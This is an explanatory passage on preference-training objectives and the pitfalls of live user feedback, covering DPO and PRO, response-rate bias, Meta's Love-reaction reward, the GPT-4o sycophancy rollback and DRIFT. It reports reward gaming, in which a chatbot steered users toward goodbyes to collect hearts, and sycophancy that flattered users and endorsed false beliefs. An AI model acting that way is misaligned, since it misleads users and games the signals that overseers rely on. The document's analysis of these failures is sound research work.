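The full regulariser compares every response with every other. Ordinary DPO computes it only for labelled pairs, so its value doesn't change when both responses in a pair, *a* and *b*, become less likely by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives *a* a probability of 20%, *b* 10% and all other responses 70% combined, and the policy now gives them 10%, 5% and 85%. The probabilities of *a* and *b* have both halved, so the margin between them is still zero and the regulariser is unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination.

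Because the regulariser needs no labels, it can also include unrated responses. There are too many to list, so PRO combines them into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses. In the example, with $\beta$ at 1, the implicit reward is −0.69 for *a* and 0.19 for the hyper response, and PRO penalises this gap. For preference pairs, one version of the method is equivalent to DPO with artificial ties between each labelled response and the hyper response.

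Other kinds of feedback require changing only the first term. Numerical ratings use the same score as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which is a response's average rating minus the overall average. Adding two more rated answers per prompt raised PRO's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 45.9 to 49.5.

Guo and colleagues prove that at PRO's optimum, if one exists, every response with a score of zero has the same ratio of policy to reference probability as the unrated responses taken together. Responses with positive scores have a higher ratio, and responses with negative scores have a lower one. But PRO groups the unrated responses into one hyper response and fixes only their total probability. A bad unrated response can still gain probability while the others lose it, although most unrated responses start with tiny probabilities.

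In tests on Pythia-6.9B with HH-RLHF, DPO's answers became much longer and its win rate fell as training went on, while PRO's length and win rate stayed about the same with both pairs and binary feedback. KTO's average answer length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.6%, so dropping the pairwise comparison doesn't by itself prevent longer answers and a lower win rate.

### When every rated response has critics

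Now suppose that 60% of users approve of *a* and 40% disapprove, that the same is true of *b*, and that nobody has rated *c*. A simple loss adds up the log-probabilities, positive for approvals and negative for disapprovals. If a disapproval counts twice as much as an approval, each response has a net weight of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and training maximises

$$-0.2\log\pi(a\mid x)-0.2\log\pi(b\mid x)$$

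This grows without limit as *a* and *b* disappear, so *c* ends up with all the probability, even though most users liked both *a* and *b*. With equal weights, the same labels make both signs positive, and the best policy produces *a* and *b* half the time each and never *c*. KTO with doubled disapproval weights also pushes both responses down, though its steps shrink, and a KL term can stop the fall early.

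PRO would avoid this outcome. If *a* and *b* are the only labelled responses and have equally many labels, both have average approval, so their scores are zero and neither loses probability to *c*. But the scores would also be zero if only 10% of users approved of each, so PRO can't learn that both responses are bad unless the data also contain better ones.

Opposite labels on the same preference pair carry less of this risk. If the labels are evenly split and the margin is zero, their updates cancel out, including any side effect on *c*. Conflicts across different pairs don't cancel in this way. Razin and colleagues show in theory that the probability of a preferred response falls further when the same response is rejected in other training examples.

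Under this mechanism, disputed responses should lose probability to an unrated one, but the main experiments on displacement, squeezing, BNF and PRO don't test this with real conflicting labels. Razin and colleagues used a judge model and a reward model to label their refusals. Ren and Sutherland, and Guo and colleagues, trained on HH-RLHF, whose human labels probably include differences in taste, but they didn't separate out the pairs where tastes differed. A direct test would need approvals and disapprovals of the same responses from identifiable users. Researchers could train on them with several disapproval weights, track the probability of unrated responses, and ask the same users to rate what the model then writes.

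### The case for negative signals

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that disapprovals are more reliable than approvals. Deciding which response is better requires judging accuracy, tone, length and much else at once, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. Asking what is wrong with a response can produce separate, checkable answers, such as a false statement or a broken format. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. Each new prohibition rules out more responses and never readmits one. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining response is acceptable.

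Cheng also argues that preference comparisons cause sycophancy, because annotators tend to favour answers that agree with them. But annotators can also reject answers because they disagree with them. Asking for rejections removes this bias only if annotators have to name an error that others can check.

The position paper reports no new experiments, so its argument relies on earlier work. According to Cheng, Negative Sample Reinforcement penalises wrong solutions without rewarding right ones and matches standard reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. Negative Preference Optimization makes models forget chosen texts, and Constitutional AI, which has a model criticise its own answers against written principles, does better on harmlessness than ordinary human-feedback training. These tasks have something definite to avoid, such as a wrong solution, a text to forget or a breach of a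 principle, so the results don't show what happens when one user prefers what another considers an error.

Two other methods on Cheng's list give weaker support. KTO also learns from approvals, and by default it gives them the same weight as disapprovals. Cheng groups BNF with methods that use only negative signals or emphasise them, but BNF also trains on both positive and negative signals, and its name refers to the shape of the loss. Distributional Dispreference Optimization is more relevant to the question of taste because, according to Cheng, it learns from dispreferred responses and needs no positive examples. But a response can lose a comparison without containing an error, so success on such data wouldn't show that disapprovals mark fixed prohibitions.

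Guo and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a test on HH-RLHF with 99% of the approved responses removed. With a stronger regulariser, PRO did better on this reduced data than on the full data, where its win rate was 53.4%. Feedback that is mostly negative can therefore improve a model on human preference data, but only if the loss keeps the policy close enough to a good reference model.

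According to Cheng, the mathematical results occur because penalising wrong solutions moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. The squeezing effect works the same way. This shift helps when the most likely remaining response is a correct solution and does harm when it is an unsafe answer or the vague remark about sleep. The refusal experiment doesn't refute Cheng, because many of the rejected responses were acceptable refusals that had only been ranked below another response.

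The argument fails for matters of taste because the prohibitions conflict. Some users reject the detailed answer as too long, and others reject the short one as too thin. If training treats both complaints as prohibitions, it rules out both answers and leaves *c*. Whether an answer is too long also depends on the reader's circumstances, so the complaint lacks the stability that Cheng expects of a negative constraint. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logic, and positive preferences for the rest. For the sleep question, a disapproval that identifies a false claim about sleeping tablets should count against the answer for every user, while a disapproval of its length should count only for users who share that taste.

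## When feedback from live products misleads the objective

An objective can weight approvals and disapprovals as its designers intended and still produce a worse model. Few users of a live product rate anything, and those who do may differ from the rest. People also approve of some answers that mislead them.

### Who responds

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, citing a May 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a company that helps developers collect feedback on language models. A notice for a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts it at less than 1%. Both figures are a vendor's estimates, and they count users rather than messages.

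Suppose 10,000 people read the detailed sleep answer, *b*. 6,000 of them like it and 4,000 don't. If 1% of the satisfied readers and 3% of the dissatisfied ones press a button, *b* gets 60 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. The majority has become a third of the labels. In general, if $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

$$\frac{q_{\text{labels}}}{1-q_{\text{labels}}}=\frac{q_{\text{users}}}{1-q_{\text{users}}}\cdot\frac{s_+}{s_-}$$

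A 60% majority of satisfied users becomes a minority in the feedback once dissatisfied users respond more than 1.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. KTO with equal weights would push *b* down, and BCO with equally weighted labels would settle it 0.69 below the reference point instead of 0.41 above.

Weighting the dataset's approvals and disapprovals to balance them removes this error if neither response rate varies from answer to answer. The bias then lowers the approval odds of *b* and of the whole dataset by the same factor, so *b* still comes out above average.

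But the response rates probably vary. Suppose 40% of readers like the vague answer, *c*, and the others mostly leave without rating it, so that both groups respond at 1%. *c* then gets 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, an approval share of 40%, against 33% for *b*. The labels rank the two answers in the wrong order, and no single pair of weights for approvals and disapprovals can reverse that. A developer who knew the response rates could divide each count by its rate and recover the true shares, but the labels don't contain the rates. To estimate them, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users for a rating and get most of them to answer.

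It isn't clear whether satisfied or dissatisfied users give more feedback. About three-quarters of the thumbs in the Claude samples were positive. In WildFeedback, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 labelled using users' follow-up messages, 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. Perhaps pleased users press a button while annoyed ones type a correction. If so, the bias depends on which kind of feedback the developer records.

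### Training on "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes training on the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds.

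The reward model P[Love] predicts whether a message will get a heart. It was trained on a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative, whether the user was content, bored or angry. A model trained this way estimates the share of readers who like a message multiplied by the share of those who react. If 60% of readers like one message and 1% of those react, it gets 60 hearts per 10,000 readers. If only 30% like a cheerful goodbye but 3% of those react, it gets 90.

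P[Love] predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

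They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. At each step the model wrote four responses and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

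| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts rose 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but they also report a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. That percentage means little, because a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed zero. If the drop of 0.25 is read as a Bradley–Terry difference, it implies that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

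The model had also learned to attract hearts by steering conversations towards a goodbye, without asking for hearts outright or being more useful. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. With a weight of 0.3 on P[Love], the model wrote lines such as "bye, sending love!", and when a user typed gibberish it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

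The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the average is little guide to results for people who asked a practical question and wanted a correct answer. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit a goodbye only where one is appropriate. They left this for future work.

Some users also rate dishonestly on purpose, so a developer can't assume that every label is sincere.

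### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

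OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results from training with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

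A small change in weights can cause such a shift. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above an agreeable answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the correction leads by 0.4 points, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the agreeable answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well. Its user trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, a model that has become too agreeable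 through training on these ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when such trials look good.

### Why training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which this happens. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Subtracting the old rate of agreement from the new one gives

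$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(A=1)-\Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the reference model's responses. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ here.) Agreement increases exactly when agreeing goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy moves little, the change is approximately

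$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\phi(1-\phi)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the reference model's responses that agree and $\bar r$ is the average reward of each kind.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The best policy agrees 29% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 97% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference model almost always corrects the belief, since $\phi(1-\phi)$ is then close to zero. This holds only when training keeps the policy close to the reference model. With the same reward gap and $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that agrees once in a thousand responses would agree 13% of the time after training.

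Strong training can also raise agreement when agreeing answers have the lower average reward. If every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3, agreement falls when $\beta$ is 2 but rises when $\beta$ is 0.5. It rises at 0.5 because the few agreeing answers that people love come to dominate.

The reward difference must come from the labels. Shapira and colleagues consider comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, and average the log odds that the agreeing answer wins. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when the average log odds are positive. This can fail even when agreeing answers win most of the time. If they win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average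 log odds are slightly negative.

Users' bias towards answers that match their beliefs doesn't cancel out when they hold opposite opinions. Suppose response *a* affirms a claim and response *b* denies it. Believers prefer *a* and sceptics prefer *b*, so their labels conflict over the claim itself. But their prompts reveal what they believe, so the model learns from both groups to agree with whoever is asking. The same mechanism resolves conflicts over length when users state their preference in the prompt, but on questions of fact it produces sycophancy.

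Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had another model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, the selected response was sycophantic more often as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it was sycophantic less often. The model in the first step was told to write agreeing responses, so the 30–40% isn't an estimate of how often a deployed model would give in.

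Their account gives a reason to be particularly wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They conjecture, but don't test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that share it. Independent annotators are less likely to hold it. In a live product, the person rating an answer has nearly always written the prompt.

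Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. In the example with a constant difference of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in this agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training may favour responses that the detector misses.

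Later evidence suggests that the harm won't show up in users' satisfaction. According to a summary in HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*, a study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that talking to a sycophantic model made people more certain they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise. Participants still preferred these models.

### DRIFT: real complaints and fresh alternatives

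If approvals are scarce and tend to reward flattery, a developer could rely on complaints instead. DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training) finds complaints in users' messages rather than in button presses. When a user corrects the model or asks it to try again, DRIFT uses the response that prompted the complaint as the rejected response in a preference pair. The model being trained then writes the preferred response, with the complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt. A standard DPO step trains the model on these pairs. In the next round, the updated model writes new preferred responses, while the rejected ones stay the same.

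Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods that generate part of their own data. SPIN reverses DRIFT's pairing, using responses that satisfied users as winners and the model's own as losers. IterDPO has the model write both responses and includes the user's complaint only in the prompt for the winner. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users, and the win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.

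| Model | Training | WildBench | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B | SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| 7B | IterDPO | 48.9 | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| 7B | DRIFT | 51.1 | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| 14B | None | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B | SPIN | 44.0 | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| 14B | IterDPO | 56.6 | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| 14B | DRIFT | 57.6 | 46.8% | 43.5% |

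DRIFT did best on WildBench, but IterDPO had higher win rates for the larger model. Using all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate by 9 points, but by only 3 after adjusting for length, so longer answers accounted for much of the gain. DRIFT was also the steadiest method. Over five rounds, the 7B model's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and was still 51.2 in the fifth.

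It is less clear that the complaints themselves caused the improvement. Hiding the complaint when the model wrote its new response lowered the WildBench score only from 51.7 to 51.0. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses and no user had complained. In WildFeedback, every losing response came from ChatGPT, in conversations collected by 2024, and every winning response came from the model being trained. SPIN, which trained the model towards old ChatGPT responses, did badly. Some of the difference may therefore come from moving away from another model's answers, whatever users thought of them. This could be tested by using ChatGPT responses that drew neither praise nor complaint as the losing responses.

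The theory behind DRIFT assumes that a fair share of the new responses are better than the ones they replace, but the method doesn't check this. The assumption is weakest where users disagree. If 40% of readers complain that *b* is too long, DRIFT turns each complaint into a label against *b*, while the 60% who liked it contribute nothing. Complaints can also be mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, the correct answer becomes the loser, and the model writes the winner with the user's objection in its context, where models tend to give in. Wang and colleagues tested for toxic text and jailbreaks and found little change, but they didn't test for sycophancy.

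Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got less encouraging results with the same kind of data. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they tried to improve a model using the content of users' follow-up remarks. This helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on WildBench.

### Finding out who lost

An average can hide all these failures. Suppose 70% of users like short answers and 30% like detailed ones, and each group initially prefers the model's answers to a rival's half the time. After training, the first group prefers them 65% of the time and the second 35%. The average win rate has risen from 50% to 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35 = 56%, although it has fallen by 15 points for the second group. If that group votes a third as often as the first, it supplies one vote in eight, and the measured win rate is 61%. If its members stop using the product, the measured rate rises to 65%.

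Reporting the win rate for each group would reveal the loss if the evaluation included enough people from the smaller group. With 500 judgements, about 150 come from that group, and the margin of error on its win rate is about 8 points either way. Meta's breakdown of Love reactions by type of conversation partly does this, but it doesn't separate people with opposite tastes who both ask for relationship advice.

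A developer who doesn't know the groups can still report results separately for disputed items, the prompts and responses that have drawn both approval and disapproval. For these items, the developer can compare how users split with how often the trained model now gives each answer. If 60% of users prefer the short sleep answer and the model has gone from writing it half the time to nearly always, it now rarely gives the answer the other 40% prefer. A win rate averaged over mostly undisputed prompts would hardly show this.

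Training can make unrated responses more likely without any label recording the change, so developers need to measure those responses separately. One way is to sample new responses before and after training and count what has changed. Han and colleagues did this with "bye" and found a habit that was not visible in the rising number of hearts. For factual questions, the developer can add a false belief to the prompt and check the answers against the truth instead of asking users whether they were pleased. For matters of taste, a random sample of users, including people who never press a feedback button, would have to judge the new responses.
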